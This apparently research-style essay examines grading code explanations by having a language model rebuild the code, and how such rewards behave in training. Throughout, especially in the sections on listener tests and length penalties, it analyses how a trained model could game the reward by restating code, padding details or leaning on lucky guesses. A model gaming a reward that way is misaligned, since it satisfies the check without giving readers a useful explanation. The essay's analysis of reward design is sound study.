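Nearly all students eventually succeeded, but many of their attempts failed, and in training every attempt receives a reward score. If students stopped after their first success, the share of submissions that passed equals the success rate divided by the mean number of attempts. That share is about 72% for counting even numbers, 46% for finding the last zero and 37% for finding one string in another. A few students who made many attempts lower these figures, since most needed only one or two.

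To see which explanations passed, Denny and colleagues randomly sampled 200 submissions for each function, 1,600 in all, and sorted them by SOLO level. They left out the extended abstract level and added a "direct recitation" category for answers that went through the code line by line or copied parts of it without showing any understanding. Multistructural answers described all the parts correctly but didn't fully connect them. Two researchers independently coded the answers for two of the functions, with a kappa of 0.79, and then divided up the rest.

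Explanations at the two lowest levels almost always produced wrong code. Direct recitations and multistructural explanations passed somewhat more often than they failed. The vast majority of relational explanations passed.

The grader therefore accepted many restatements, as the argument about sets predicts, but restating the code was not the students' best strategy. Denny and colleagues suggested that these explanations were ambiguous or lacked details. A human grader may overlook such gaps when the main idea is there, whereas a language model may fill them in with a plausible but wrong reading. The argument about sets assumes a complete restatement, which many students didn't write.

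Smith and Zilles had thought the opposite might happen. Earlier work had found that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, struggled most with prompts that were too abstract or too wordy. They took this as a hint that terse multistructural answers might work best.

The shortest successful explanations in the Auckland labs were very abstract. One student got the mark for string reversal with "flips a string", and another passed the even-number task with "find how many numbers divisible by 2". Neither explanation describes the steps in the code, but the model could already write code to reverse a string and count even numbers. The longest successful explanation of the even-number function took more than 150 words. It described the loop step by step, including the `i++`, and identified the result as a count of the even numbers only at the end.

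The grader treated all of these alike. Denny and colleagues warned that line-by-line explanations might pass, which would reinforce the habit of writing them. They also noted that the same explanation could sometimes produce correct code and sometimes incorrect code, and suggested generating several programs from each explanation.

### The lab with a length limit

The first lab had no length limit. The second had a limit of 250 characters according to the method description, or 255 according to the results. The proportion of relational explanations was higher in the second lab, so the limit may have discouraged line-by-line answers.

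Denny and colleagues offered two other explanations. The students might have become better at understanding code by the second lab, or they might have noticed in the first that relational answers worked better and then aimed for them. The two labs also used different functions, and a phrase like "reverses a string" may come to mind more easily than a description of the last-zero function. The limit can't have affected many answers directly, because the median length was similar in both labs. Its main visible effect was to remove a few extremely long answers.

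If the students did change their approach because relational answers had worked, then they learned from the reward to avoid restatement, which is the opposite of what the set argument predicts for a model. But the students also had reasons to avoid restatement that a model in training would lack. They had been instructed not to describe the code line by line, and a long explanation takes effort to type. A model doesn't experience that effort, so a long explanation has no drawback for it unless the reward penalizes length.

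### Why students' slips would not protect a reward for models

The Auckland results probably make restatement look weaker than it is. The instructions asked for a high-level description, so many of the students who restated the code anyway may have been unable to work out its purpose. This would fit Lister and colleagues' exam, where multistructural answers were most common among the weaker students. Some of the restatements may therefore have failed more because the students understood the code poorly than because they restated it.

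The classification rules also favoured relational explanations, because Denny and colleagues counted an answer as relational if it described every step and then gave the purpose. The 150-word answer about even numbers would count as relational under this rule. Some of the success of relational explanations may therefore come from answers that also restated the code.

Training would also strongly push a model to stop making the slips that lose students marks. A restatement that leaves out a detail may fail the tests and earn nothing, while a complete one earns full marks, so training would favour complete restatements over careless ones even if it also favoured relational explanations.

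The outcome then depends on which kind of explanation fails the tests more often. In Auckland, restatements passed less often than relational explanations, so a reward would have pushed a model with the same weaknesses towards relational explanations. For a careful model explaining short, familiar functions, both kinds should pass with probability close to 1. All the explanations in a group would then usually earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal. The reward wouldn't push the model towards restating code, but it also wouldn't discourage a model that already did.

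On unusual code, $r$ could well be larger than $q$. Lister and colleagues discuss an exam question whose code goes backwards through two sorted arrays and counts the numbers they share. The loop ends before it reaches the first position of either array. For [1, 2, 4, 7] and [1, 2, 5, 7] the count is therefore 2, although the arrays have three numbers in common. In an earlier study, 21% of students answered 3. When eight teachers worked through the question aloud, five reasoned about the code's purpose, and two of those five missed that the loop ends early.

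Suppose an explanation says that this code "counts the numbers that two sorted arrays have in common". A language model would probably write the ordinary version of the code, which returns 3 and fails the test. If the explanation instead restates the code and includes "while i1 and i2 are both greater than 0", the model would probably write a version that returns 2 and passes. A relational explanation can also pass if it adds that the code ignores the first element of each array, but its writer has to notice this, while someone restating the code only has to copy the condition.

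The eight Auckland functions had no such oddities. Each did what a short familiar phrase suggests, so a relational explanation could leave almost all the details to the model that rebuilt the code. One student doubted that the exercise would work for more complex problems. The results don't show whether it would, but a restatement would have the greatest advantage on code with unusual details.

### Codex and later models

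Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on public code, is an early example of a model that tended to restate code. Sarsa, Denny and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations with Large Language Models*, tried many prompts and found that it very rarely described code at a high level. Even when the prompt ended with "A high-level description of the above program:", Codex usually went through the code line by line. It occasionally gave a more abstract description, such as that a program "checks if a number is divisible by 3, 5, or both".

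In their main test, Sarsa and colleagues asked Codex for step-by-step explanations of four short Python programs, five for each program. Of the 20 explanations, 90% covered every part of the code, but only 117 of their 174 lines (67.2%) were correct. Codex often reversed comparisons, for instance by explaining `speed > 100` as a speed of less than 100. The model that rebuilds the code would then write the wrong condition, so such an explanation would probably fail the tests.

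But the errors were unevenly distributed. All five explanations of a currency converter covered the whole program with no incorrect lines. So at least a quarter of the explanations were already complete restatements, and a reward could have made such explanations more common.

Sarsa and colleagues also proposed an exercise that reverses the line-up. A student would see their own program with several explanations, one of the program itself and the others of slightly mutated copies, and would pick the one that fits. If the explanations restated the code, the student could do this by matching words to symbols, for example by checking whether "less than" matches the operator. The exercise would then test whether the student can read the notation, but not whether they understand what the program is for.

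Codex is long out of date, so its tendency to explain code line by line doesn't show how often current models restate code. Some of the Auckland students appear to have submitted text from a language model. One of these answers first says that the function reverses a string, then starts a numbered breakdown of the code, which the length limit cuts off partway through the first item. This is a single answer from 2023, so it can't establish what models usually do.

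There is better evidence that newer models make fewer mistakes. In Khatib and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's summaries reflected twice as many of the changes to operators as GPT-4's did. That result doesn't show whether the summaries were line-by-line or relational, but a model that follows code this closely should be able to write restatements with far fewer of the mistakes the students lost marks for.

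## How much a good explanation should leave out

Adding a true detail never lowers the discrimination score, so the score gives a writer no reason to leave anything out. A measure that gave such a reason would have to weigh both how many alternatives an explanation excludes (informativeness) and how much reading and working-out it spares the reader while keeping what that reader needs (useful compression).

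The standard unit of informativeness is the bit. If $N$ programs are equally likely beforehand and $n$ of them still fit after the reader sees the explanation, the explanation has supplied $\log_2(N/n)$ bits. Each bit halves the number of possible programs. The last-zero function and its seven mutants make eight programs. The vague explanation fits seven of them, so it supplies 0.19 bits. The relational explanation fits two and supplies 2 bits, and the restatement fits one and supplies 3 bits.

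The restatement's third bit of information distinguishes `i < length` from `i != length`, a difference that never affects the result. Whether that bit is worth the extra 13 words depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Descriptions in two parts

Statisticians have a method for choosing between a rough explanation of some data and a detailed one. The minimum description length principle treats learning as compression, because any regularity in the data allows a shorter description than writing the data out. In its simplest form, which Grünwald sets out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the best hypothesis $H$ is the one that minimises

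$$\ell(H) + \ell(\text{data} \mid H).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. If the hypothesis gives the data a probability, the second term is $-\log_2 \Pr(\text{data} \mid H)$, which is small when the hypothesis makes the data likely.

Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to points. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to record. A polynomial of degree $n-1$ can pass through all $n$ points and leave no errors, but it takes many bits to state, and it follows the random fluctuations so closely that it typically predicts new points badly. The total number of bits for the curve and its errors is smallest for a fairly simple curve with small errors.

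The discrimination score penalizes an explanation for what it leaves open but not for its length. This is like choosing a curve only by how closely it fits the data, regardless of its complexity, and a restatement of the code is like the curve that passes through every point.

Putting the first term, the length of the explanation, back can change the result even when the data are the exact source text. Suppose that each word of an explanation takes 10 bits. The restatement then takes 290 bits, and specifying the source takes almost no more. The relational explanation takes 160 bits, plus the bits needed to pick out this source from everything a programmer might write after reading it. Its total is lower if those extra bits number fewer than 130. This only requires that a programmer would write exactly this source with a probability above $2^{-130}$, which is easily met for such a short function.

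However, this sum lets the writer of the relational explanation send the missing bits separately. In a round trip or a line-up, the listener gets only the explanation. If the listener has to recover the exact text, the restatement does better than the relational explanation.

Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, which also complicates the figure of 10 bits per word. For an explanation in words, the code is the reader's vocabulary. A programmer can understand "merge sort" from those two words, but a beginner may need several paragraphs. Switching between general-purpose programming languages provably changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant. That constant matters little for long sequences of data, but it can easily exceed the length of a sentence. So the best length for an explanation depends on the reader.

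### Detail that bears on a target

Minimum description length, applied to source text, requires accounting for every character. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) argued in *The information bottleneck method* that a summary is well defined only once someone has chosen what it should be informative about. In their example of recorded speech, a transcript is far smaller than the sound wave and keeps what matters if the target is the words, but different features are relevant if the target is the speaker's identity.

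Let $P$ be the program, $E$ its explanation and $Y$ the target. The method chooses explanations that minimise

$$I(E; P) - \beta\, I(E; Y).$$

Here $I(E;P)$ is the average number of bits the explanation gives about which program it describes, and $I(E;Y)$ is the average number it gives about the target. The constant $\beta$ sets the value of each bit about the target. At $\beta = 0$ these bits have no value, so "This is a function" is a good enough explanation for every program. As $\beta$ grows, the method favours more detail.

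The eight programs show how the choice of target changes the answer. Suppose that each is equally likely and that a writer explains all eight in the same manner. A writer who restates them produces eight different texts. One who describes their behaviour produces seven, because the original and the mutant with `i != length` behave alike and get the same text. A vague writer produces two: "Searches the array for zeros" for seven of the programs, and "Searches the array for non-zero elements" for the other. With $\beta = 2$, where a lower result is better:

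| Manner of explaining | Bits about the program | Bits about its behaviour | Result if the target is the text | Result if the target is behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 3.00 | 2.75 | -3.00 | -2.50 |
| Relational | 2.75 | 2.75 | -2.75 | -2.75 |
| Vague | 0.54 | 0.54 | -0.54 | -0.54 |

If the target is the program's text, every bit of information about the program is also a bit about the target, so the restatement is optimal for any $\beta$ above 1. If the target is the program's behaviour, the restatement uses a quarter of a bit on a distinction that doesn't affect the output, and the relational explanation is better at every value of $\beta$.

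The waste is small only because the set contains a single equivalent mutant. If the listener were choosing among 1,024 equally likely versions of the function, all with the same behaviour, a restatement would use ten bits just to identify which one the programmer had written.

### What speakers and scientists leave out

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, similarly advised speakers to be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more. In his example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. The "current purposes" correspond to the target $Y$.

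Grice had doubts about the second half of this advice, not to say more than is needed, since saying too much might only waste time. But he also noted that extra information can confuse people by raising side issues, and that hearers may assume it was included for a reason. For example, someone who reads that a loop runs "while i is less than length" may wonder why the writer mentioned the comparison, and look for a problem with the array bounds that doesn't exist. The discrimination score doesn't measure whether a true but unnecessary detail misleads readers in this way.

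Rational speech act models, which cognitive scientists use to predict how speakers choose their words, turn this trade-off into a calculation. The utility of saying $E$ to convey $w$ is

$$U(E; w) = \log_2 \Pr(w \mid E) - C(E),$$

where $\Pr(w \mid E)$ is the probability that a literal listener gives to $w$ after hearing $E$, and $C(E)$ is the cost of saying it. The higher the utility, the more likely the speaker is to choose those words.

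Suppose each word reduces the utility of an explanation by $c$ bits, and the listener initially considers the eight programs equally likely. If $w$ is the exact program, the utilities are $-29c$ for the restatement, $-1 - 16c$ for the relational explanation and $-2.81 - 5c$ for the vague one. The relational explanation is best only when $c$ is between about 0.08 and 0.16. The restatement is best when $c$ is below that range, and the vague explanation is best when $c$ is above it.

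If $w$ is the function's behaviour, the lower threshold disappears, because the relational explanation already leaves no doubt about the behaviour and so beats the restatement at any positive penalty on words. But the vague explanation still beats the relational one once the penalty reaches about 0.16, so the penalty still needs to be set carefully even with the right target.

Philosophers of science also debate how much detail an explanation should contain. Strevens (2011), summarising his book *Depth*, argues that a good explanation tells the least detailed causal story that still implies the outcome, or at least makes it highly probable. For example, the standard explanation of Boyle's law ignores collisions between gas molecules, which happen but make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law. A review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the procedure as making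 an accurate causal model more abstract while optimising for generality, cohesion and accuracy.

The last-zero function returns 1 for [0, 0] because there is a zero at index 1 and each new zero overwrites `x`. An explanation of this result can leave out the starting value of `x`, because the loop overwrites it. For [7], the starting value determines the result because the loop never overwrites it. An explanation of the whole function has to cover every input, so it needs both the starting value and the overwriting. It can leave out whether the loop condition uses `<` or `!=`, because that choice doesn't affect the result for any permitted input.

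This test suits questions about particular results better than general requests to explain some code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* says that causal accounts such as Strevens's are meant to explain why or how something happens, not what something is. "What does this function do?" is partly a question about what the function is.

*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* disagrees with Strevens and argues that adding information always improves an explanation. In one of its examples, a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, though anyone's cough would have annoyed him. The paper divides the explanation into a base ("Bob coughed") and a link ("If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed"). The base should be as detailed as possible, but the link should leave Bob out because "if someone coughs" covers more cases than "if Bob coughs",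 which makes the link more informative.

A restatement supplies only a base, which a developer with the source open already has in full detail. Even on this view, then, the useful thing to add is the link. For the example function, the link would be something like "a loop that checks every element in order and overwrites its answer at each match ends up with the last match".

### Code that resists summary

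Some code can't be compressed. Grünwald compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The other comes from tossing a coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole sequence. A function that looks up its answer in a table of 256 random bytes is like the coin tosses. Anyone who has to predict its results without the code needs all 2,048 bits. A mutant that alters one entry changes the behaviour, so an explanation must give every entry to reliably rule out all such mutants.

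A developer who has the table on the screen needs much less. Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, divides the information in an object into regularities and accidents. Astronomical observations, for instance, consist of the laws of gravity plus measurement error, while a coin-toss sequence is almost all accident. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* draws the line exactly at the simplest model that captures all the regularity. That model contains all the meaningful information, and any further detail only describes noise. For the random table, "replaces each byte with the value in a fixed, arbitrary table" states the regularity, so listing the entries would add nothing for this developer.

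But Vitányi also proves that some objects have almost no accidental part, and writes that "the simplest explanation of such an object is the object itself". Ordinary code usually falls in between. If a table holds the squares of the numbers from 0 to 20, except that entry 12 is 145 instead of 144, a good explanation gives the rule and then the exception.

A function's purpose can also lie outside its code. `return price * 1.2;` might add a 20% tax, a service charge or a shop's markup, and a writer who sees only that line can't tell which. As Tishby and colleagues note, a compressed version can't carry more information about a target than the original did, so the writer needs another source, such as the code that calls the function or a colleague who knows. Even a writer who knows the purpose may earn no extra reward for stating it, because "multiplies the price by 1.2" already rules out every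 mutant of the constant. In Allamanis and colleagues' example with `127.0.0.1`, the model likewise rebuilt the edit equally well with and without the reason for it.

Someone who has to edit the code needs to know how it works, because programs that behave identically can need different edits. Suppose a developer wants the example function to return the index of the first zero instead of the last. Adding a `break` after `x = i` does that. In the equivalent rewrite, which searches backwards and stops at the first zero it meets, a `break` at that point would change nothing. "Returns the index of the last zero" describes both versions, so it doesn't tell the developer what to edit.

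Even the difference between `<` and `!=`, which has no effect on the current function, can become important when the code changes. If the developer changes the loop to check every second element, `i < length` still ends it safely. But with `i != length` and an array of odd length, `i` skips over `length`, so the loop reads past the end of the array and can crash.

A restatement includes the comparison but gives everything else the same emphasis. A better explanation for this developer would give the function's purpose and then explain the one mechanism they are about to change, for example, "Each later zero overwrites `x`, so stop after the first match if you want the first zero." This explanation is relational for most of the function and detailed about one line.

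Deciding what to leave out is harder when the code has a bug, because the reader doesn't know in advance which detail is wrong. A summary reveals the bug only if the writer noticed it and describes what the code really does instead of what the programmer meant to write. A writer who restates each step can include the faulty one without noticing the bug, and a reader who knows what the result should be may then spot it.

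### Restating code for people who never see it

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes a spreadsheet tool that used Codex to turn a user's English request into Python. The tool ran the code without displaying it and showed the user the result. A separate program then translated the code into numbered steps in plain language, which the user could edit and submit as a new request.

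In the paper's example, a journalist has a table with each astronaut's hours in space and list of missions, and asks for the average mission length. Some of the resulting cells are empty. The steps show that the code divided the hours by the number of times "STS" appears in the list. "STS" marks space shuttle flights, so astronauts who had flown only on other craft had a count of zero. The journalist edits the step to count the commas instead and add one. A summary such as "calculates the average mission length" would only have repeated the request.

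The program analysed the code's structure and wrote the steps from fixed templates for each operation, so they corresponded directly to what the code did. Liu and colleagues also gave the steps back to Codex to generate new code. The new code produced the same output as the old about 85% of the time, both on 126 test queries and on 191 queries from their user study.

In that study, 24 people each solved three spreadsheet problems. Half used the tool with the restated steps. The other half used a version that never described the code. It asked them to break the task into steps themselves, say what kind of output they expected and check that their request didn't depend on background knowledge.

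All 24 participants solved every problem. The group with the restated steps took 32 minutes 38 seconds on average, and the other group took 27 minutes 51 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in the number of requests they made or in their ratings of the tool's usability and the mental effort it took.

The groups did differ in how they recovered from wrong results. Participants with the restated steps recognised a partly correct answer and built on it 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. One participant immediately saw that the code had used the "Host City" column instead of "Winner". In interviews, participants said that the steps helped them to check and trust results, and 7 of the 12 said that they had picked up wording from the steps. A score for precision could plausibly reward these benefits, although the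 evidence for them is mostly qualitative and comes from a small group.

The participants didn't have the code, so the steps gave them information that wasn't on their screens. They also needed wording that they could send back as a command. Liu and colleagues say that explanation wasn't their aim, and that a step-by-step restatement might not be the right choice if it were. The other group got no description of the code, so the results don't show whether an accurate summary would have worked as well. A summary such as "Divides the hours in space by the number of shuttle missions" would also have revealed the astronaut error.

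Wording that suited Codex did not always suit people. "String" was very effective with Codex but meant nothing to users who didn't program, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with "text" after checking that this still worked with Codex. Python counts positions from 0, so their tool added 1 to each position before showing it to the user and subtracted 1 before sending it back. A reward based only on a model's success with an explanation would give the writer no reason to make such changes.

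### Rewarding what the reader can newly do

A good explanation saves developers from having to trace code they can already see, but the formulas for information don't measure that benefit. A more direct approach is to test what the explanation lets readers do that they couldn't do before, such as predict the function's output for a new array.

Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, used a reward of this kind for summaries of what a student knows. One language model reads a student's past answers and writes a summary. A second model sees only the summary and predicts whether the student will get other questions right. Their general formula combines accuracy in reconstructing past answers and predicting new ones with the summary's length and any rules about its structure. In the training run they report, they rewarded the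 first model only for the accuracy of the second model's predictions on 20 unseen questions per student.

The writer was trained on 800 simulated students, each with 50 answered questions, and tested on 200 more. Its summaries soon led to better predictions than GPT-4o's did. GPT-5 compared the summaries with the students' true abilities and rated them as increasingly accurate and specific. But although the predictions improved, the writer didn't become significantly better at detecting misconceptions that a teacher might care about, such as a student always going wrong when multiplying by 9.

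A separate comparison gives an idea of what would happen if the writer simply copied out the student's answers. Berthon and van der Schaar had each model predict new answers directly from the full history, and then from a summary that the same model had written:

| Model | From the full history | From its own summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 87% |

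A listener given a copy of the history would be in roughly the situation shown in the middle column. A reward for unseen questions would favour the summary with Gemma as the listener, but the copy with GPT-4o, which can find the patterns in the raw answers by itself. The test therefore penalizes copying only if the listener struggles to find those patterns without a summary.

Copying works even better for code than for a student's answers. A list of answers covers only the questions the student has already answered, so the listener has to guess how the pattern continues. But a program's text determines the output for every permitted input, so a listener who can follow the steps of a complete restatement can work out the output even for an array nobody has tried. Testing the listener on held-out inputs therefore doesn't detect copying.

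One remedy is to limit how much working the listener can do. Suppose a function adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$ with a loop. For $n = 1000$, a listener following a restatement has to do a thousand additions, while a listener who reads "returns the sum of the numbers from 1 to n" can use the formula $n(n+1)/2$ and get 500,500 in one step. If the listener has room for only a few lines of working, only the relational explanation passes. Both would pass with $n = 3$, so the inputs have to be large enough that stepping through the loop exceeds the limit.

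Another is to give the listener the code as well, and reward only the improvement that the explanation brings:

$$G(E) = \text{Acc}(p, E) - \text{Acc}(p).$$

$\text{Acc}(p)$ is the listener's accuracy with the program alone, and $\text{Acc}(p, E)$ is its accuracy with the program and the explanation. This resembles Allamanis and colleagues' lift, except that the baseline is the code instead of an uninformative comment. If the listener can read the notation, a restatement should improve its accuracy by almost nothing. But a good explanation doesn't help a listener that traces the code without mistakes either. All the explanations in a GRPO group would then get zero reward, leaving the writer with no training signal. This measure therefore also needs a listener that has limited room for working or finds the code difficult.

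The writer learns to include what the questions test. If they cover only outputs, the writer still earns nothing for explaining the purpose of `price * 1.2` or the mechanism a developer needs to understand to change the code. An examiner could add questions about edits, such as what the last-zero function would return for [0, 0] with a `break` after `x = i`. If the questions use only a handful of short arrays, a writer can also list the answers instead of explaining the function.

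## Length limits and length penalties

An examiner can discourage restatement by limiting the length of explanations, as Denny and colleagues did in their second lab, or by subtracting a penalty that grows with each word. Either method can make the relational explanation of the example function score higher than a restatement. But the right limit or penalty differs from one function to the next, and a restatement can also be short.

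### A penalty for each word

Let $|E|$ be the number of words in the explanation and $\lambda$ the penalty per word. The penalised reward is

$$R_\lambda(E) = D(E) - \lambda\,|E|.$$

Here are the rewards for the three explanations of the last-zero function, with all seven mutants, a literal listener and three values of $\lambda$:

| Explanation | Words | Score | $\lambda = 0.005$ | $\lambda = 0.03$ | $\lambda = 0.07$ |
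|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 29 | 7/7 | **0.86** | 0.13 | -1.03 |
| Relational | 16 | 6/7 | 0.78 | **0.38** | -0.26 |
| Vague | 5 | 1/7 | 0.12 | -0.01 | **-0.21** |

The relational explanation beats the restatement when $6/7 - 16\lambda > 1 - 29\lambda$, or $\lambda > 1/91 \approx 0.011$. It beats the vague explanation when $6/7 - 16\lambda > 1/7 - 5\lambda$, or $\lambda < 5/77 \approx 0.065$. The restatement scores highest below this range, and the vague explanation scores highest above it. If the examiner accepts an empty answer, which has a reward of 0, the upper limit falls to about 0.054.

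A real writer can choose from far more than three texts, which narrows the window further. Adding a phrase raises the reward only if it rules out an additional share of mutants larger than $\lambda$ times its number of words. The phrase "or -1 if there is none" has six words and rules out one mutant in seven, so dropping it raises the reward once $\lambda$ exceeds $1/42 \approx 0.024$. The phrase "looping while i is less than length" has seven words and rules out only the equivalent mutant, so adding it to the relational explanation raises the reward whenever $\lambda$ is below $1/49 \approx 0.020$.

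The intended explanation, with the -1 and without the loop condition, scores highest only when the penalty per word is between 0.020 and 0.024. This range also depends on the wording. If the writer shortens the loop condition to "looping while i < length", it has five words and is worth adding up to a penalty of 0.029. A rising penalty then eliminates the -1 before the loop condition, although a caller who doesn't know about the -1 may use it as an array index. A length penalty favors phrases that rule out more mutants per word, which has little to do with how much a reader needs them.

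### Why one penalty can't suit every function

Suppose a restatement has $W$ words and a score of 1, a relational explanation has $w$ words and a score of $s$, and a vague one has $v$ words and a score of $u$. With only these three to choose from, the relational explanation wins when

$$\frac{1-s}{W-w} < \lambda < \frac{s-u}{w-v}.$$

A longer function lengthens the restatement, which lowers the bottom of the window. Edge cases lengthen the relational explanation, which lowers the top. In the table, the scores stay at 1, 6/7 and 1/7, and only the lengths change. All the cases except the last-zero function are invented.

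| Function | Restatement | Relational | Vague | Window for $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last zero | 29 words | 16 words | 5 words | 0.011 to 0.065 |
| Long, with a simple purpose | 200 words | 16 words | 5 words | 0.0008 to 0.065 |
| Long, with many edge cases | 200 words | 80 words | 5 words | 0.0012 to 0.0095 |
| Short, and nearly all edge cases | 29 words | 26 words | 5 words | none |

The last-zero function needs a $\lambda$ above 0.011, and the long function with many edge cases needs one below 0.0095, so no single value works for both. For the short function that is nearly all edge cases, either the restatement or the vague explanation scores highest at every $\lambda$.

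Longer functions also have more mutants, so each edge case affects a smaller share of them. If a function has 70 mutants and an eight-word clause rules out one of them, adding the clause raises the reward only when $\lambda$ is below 0.0018.

Researchers who train models to reason more briefly have run into a similar problem. Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, found that a uniform length penalty left accuracy high on easy mathematics problems but sharply reduced it on hard ones. They therefore scaled the penalty by

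$$\alpha(\rho) = 1 - \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\rho\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. The penalty applies in full when every answer is correct, falls to 29% of its strength when half are, and disappears when none are. Together with a second change, which protected the opening steps of the reasoning early in training, this made a 7-billion-parameter model's output 55.7% shorter on average while its accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.5%. An existing method with a uniform penalty made the output 39.7% shorter, and accuracy fell to 65.2%.

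This correction probably wouldn't work for explanations. A model that restates every function will have a high pass rate on complicated functions too, so the full penalty would apply even when a good explanation needs more words.

### Caps, relative penalties and thresholds

A hard cap rejects explanations over a fixed length. A cap of 20 words excludes the restatement of the last-zero function and allows the relational explanation, but it also excludes the 80-word explanation of the long function with many edge cases. Below the cap, a writer gains nothing by being brief and can use spare words to restate part of the code. Rewarding an exact length would be worse. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that generates search queries, warns that a model can reach a target length by repeating itself.

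Another option is to scale the penalty to the length of the code. If we use the length of the restatement, $W$, as a proxy for the length of the code, the reward becomes $D(E) - \mu|E|/W$. The relational explanation then gets the highest reward for each of the first three functions in the table whenever $\mu$ is between 0.32 and 1.88. This improves on a fixed penalty per word, but it doesn't help with the short function that is nearly all edge cases.

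But the length of the code is only a rough guide to how much there is to explain. Two functions with the same behaviour may need almost the same explanation even if one is ten times as long. The relative penalty is also too small to discourage needless details in long functions. With $\mu = 1$ and a 200-word restatement, seven words about a loop condition add 0.035 to the penalty, but they add 0.143 to the reward if they rule out one of seven equivalent mutants.

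The examiner can also apply the penalty only once the score is high enough. *FrogNano* (2026) used a reward of this kind to train a coding agent. An attempt that failed its task earned nothing, and a completed successful attempt of $n$ tokens earned

$$R = \begin{cases} 1, & n \le N,\\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N), & n > N.\end{cases}$$

The agent could use $N$ tokens without penalty, and each doubling of the length beyond that added the same amount to the penalty. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a stricter condition and rewarded brevity on a problem only when all sampled answers to it were correct.

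For explanations, a simple version gives $1 - \lambda|E|$ to any explanation that scores at least $\theta$ and 0 to the rest. With $\theta = 6/7$, this works well on the last-zero function. The relational explanation and the restatement both pass, so the shorter one earns more at any positive $\lambda$ below 1/16. Dropping "or -1 if there is none" puts an explanation below the threshold, so it gets 0, and adding the loop condition only lowers the reward.

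However, 6/7 is the right threshold only because one of the seven mutants is equivalent. If two were, a complete relational explanation would score 5/7 and fail, and only texts that describe the irrelevant details would pass. If none were, an explanation could omit an edge case and still pass. The examiner would have to know how many equivalent mutants each function has, so using a threshold replaces the difficulty of choosing $\lambda$ with that of choosing $\theta$.

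### Function names as explanations

Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025), in *ReDefining Code Comprehension*, tried a limit that left almost no room for restatement. Instead of explaining a function, students had to give it a valid Python name of no more than ten words. The grading followed Smith and Zilles' method, with GPT-4o writing a function from the name.

The participants were 366 students in a large introductory programming course in the United States. In the final exam, each student received one of four functions at random:

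- count the odd numbers in a list
- collect the numbers below a threshold
- replace the numbers in a list with their absolute values
- count the strings of a given length

Students had three attempts, with feedback after each. They submitted 647 names, of which 476 were unique. The average name for each function was at most four words long.

Two researchers classified the names by SOLO level, with a kappa of 0.75, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found almost no multistructural answers, and the vast majority of relational names passed the tests. The limit may not fully explain these results, because the students had practised ordinary explanation questions since the first week of the course. Programmers also expect a function's name to describe its purpose, so the task discouraged line-by-line answers.

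But the short answers created a new fault, because GPT-4o could sometimes guess the right code from an incomplete description. One student named the string-counting function `count_strings`, without mentioning length, and GPT-4o still wrote the right code. It also had the function's parameters, a list of strings and an integer, and the assumptions stated in the question. Smith and colleagues point out that comparing the integer with the lengths of the strings is one of the few reasonable things to do with it. GPT-4o also guessed correctly from `count_same_length`, from `less_than_t` for the threshold function, and from `find_distance_to_zero` for the absolute values.

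To reduce such lucky passes, Smith and colleagues regraded the names by generating five programs from each and requiring all five to pass. `count_strings` then failed, but `count_same_length` still passed. Across the four functions, the stricter rule rejected some of the incomplete names and very few good ones. But it made the questions harder, and three of the four became somewhat worse at distinguishing stronger students from weaker ones. Generating more programs catches a guess only if the model sometimes guesses differently, which it won't do if the parameters leave one obvious interpretation.

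Smith and colleagues add that their classification was strict. They judged each name by itself, although a person who could also see the parameters might reasonably accept `count_strings`.

A length penalty would reward a model in training for leaving out anything the listener can guess. That does little harm if the eventual reader can guess it too. But a beginner may not know what a function called `count_strings` does with its integer, and an experienced developer may assume the usual behaviour when the code does something else. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* describes a similar ambiguity in its own task, where an output may be short because the user's intent is obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input.

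### Two summarisers trained with a length term

Two groups have trained summarisers with similar rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, trained a model to summarise the histories of AI agents, which include their actions and the results of their searches and tests. They hid half of the older history in blocks of about 512 tokens and gave a second, frozen model the summary and the remaining text. That model tried to reconstruct the hidden blocks, and a third model judged the result. The reward was

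$$R(S) = Q(S) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length of a summary. $Q(S)$ averages two scores over the hidden blocks and adds them together: recall, the share of the original content that the second model recovered, and precision, the share of its reconstruction that the original supports. Zhang and colleagues added the length term because reconstruction alone might favour overlong summaries that preserve most of the history. This is the same concern as with restatement in the round trip.

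With $\lambda = 0.1$, an agent that used the summaries resolved 59% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 63% when it kept its full history. The summaries cut the cost per task from \$0.286 to \$0.071. The agent resolved 51% with summaries from the same small model before training.

The result was sensitive to $\lambda$. At 0.01, the summaries became unnecessarily long without a proportional gain in performance. At 0.2, the model discarded useful information, and its score on a test of long-term memory fell from 0.47 to 0.38, below the untrained model's 0.43. Zhang and colleagues also tried 0.5, which again compressed too much. They report no run without the penalty, so they don't show how far reconstruction alone would have pushed the summaries towards copying.

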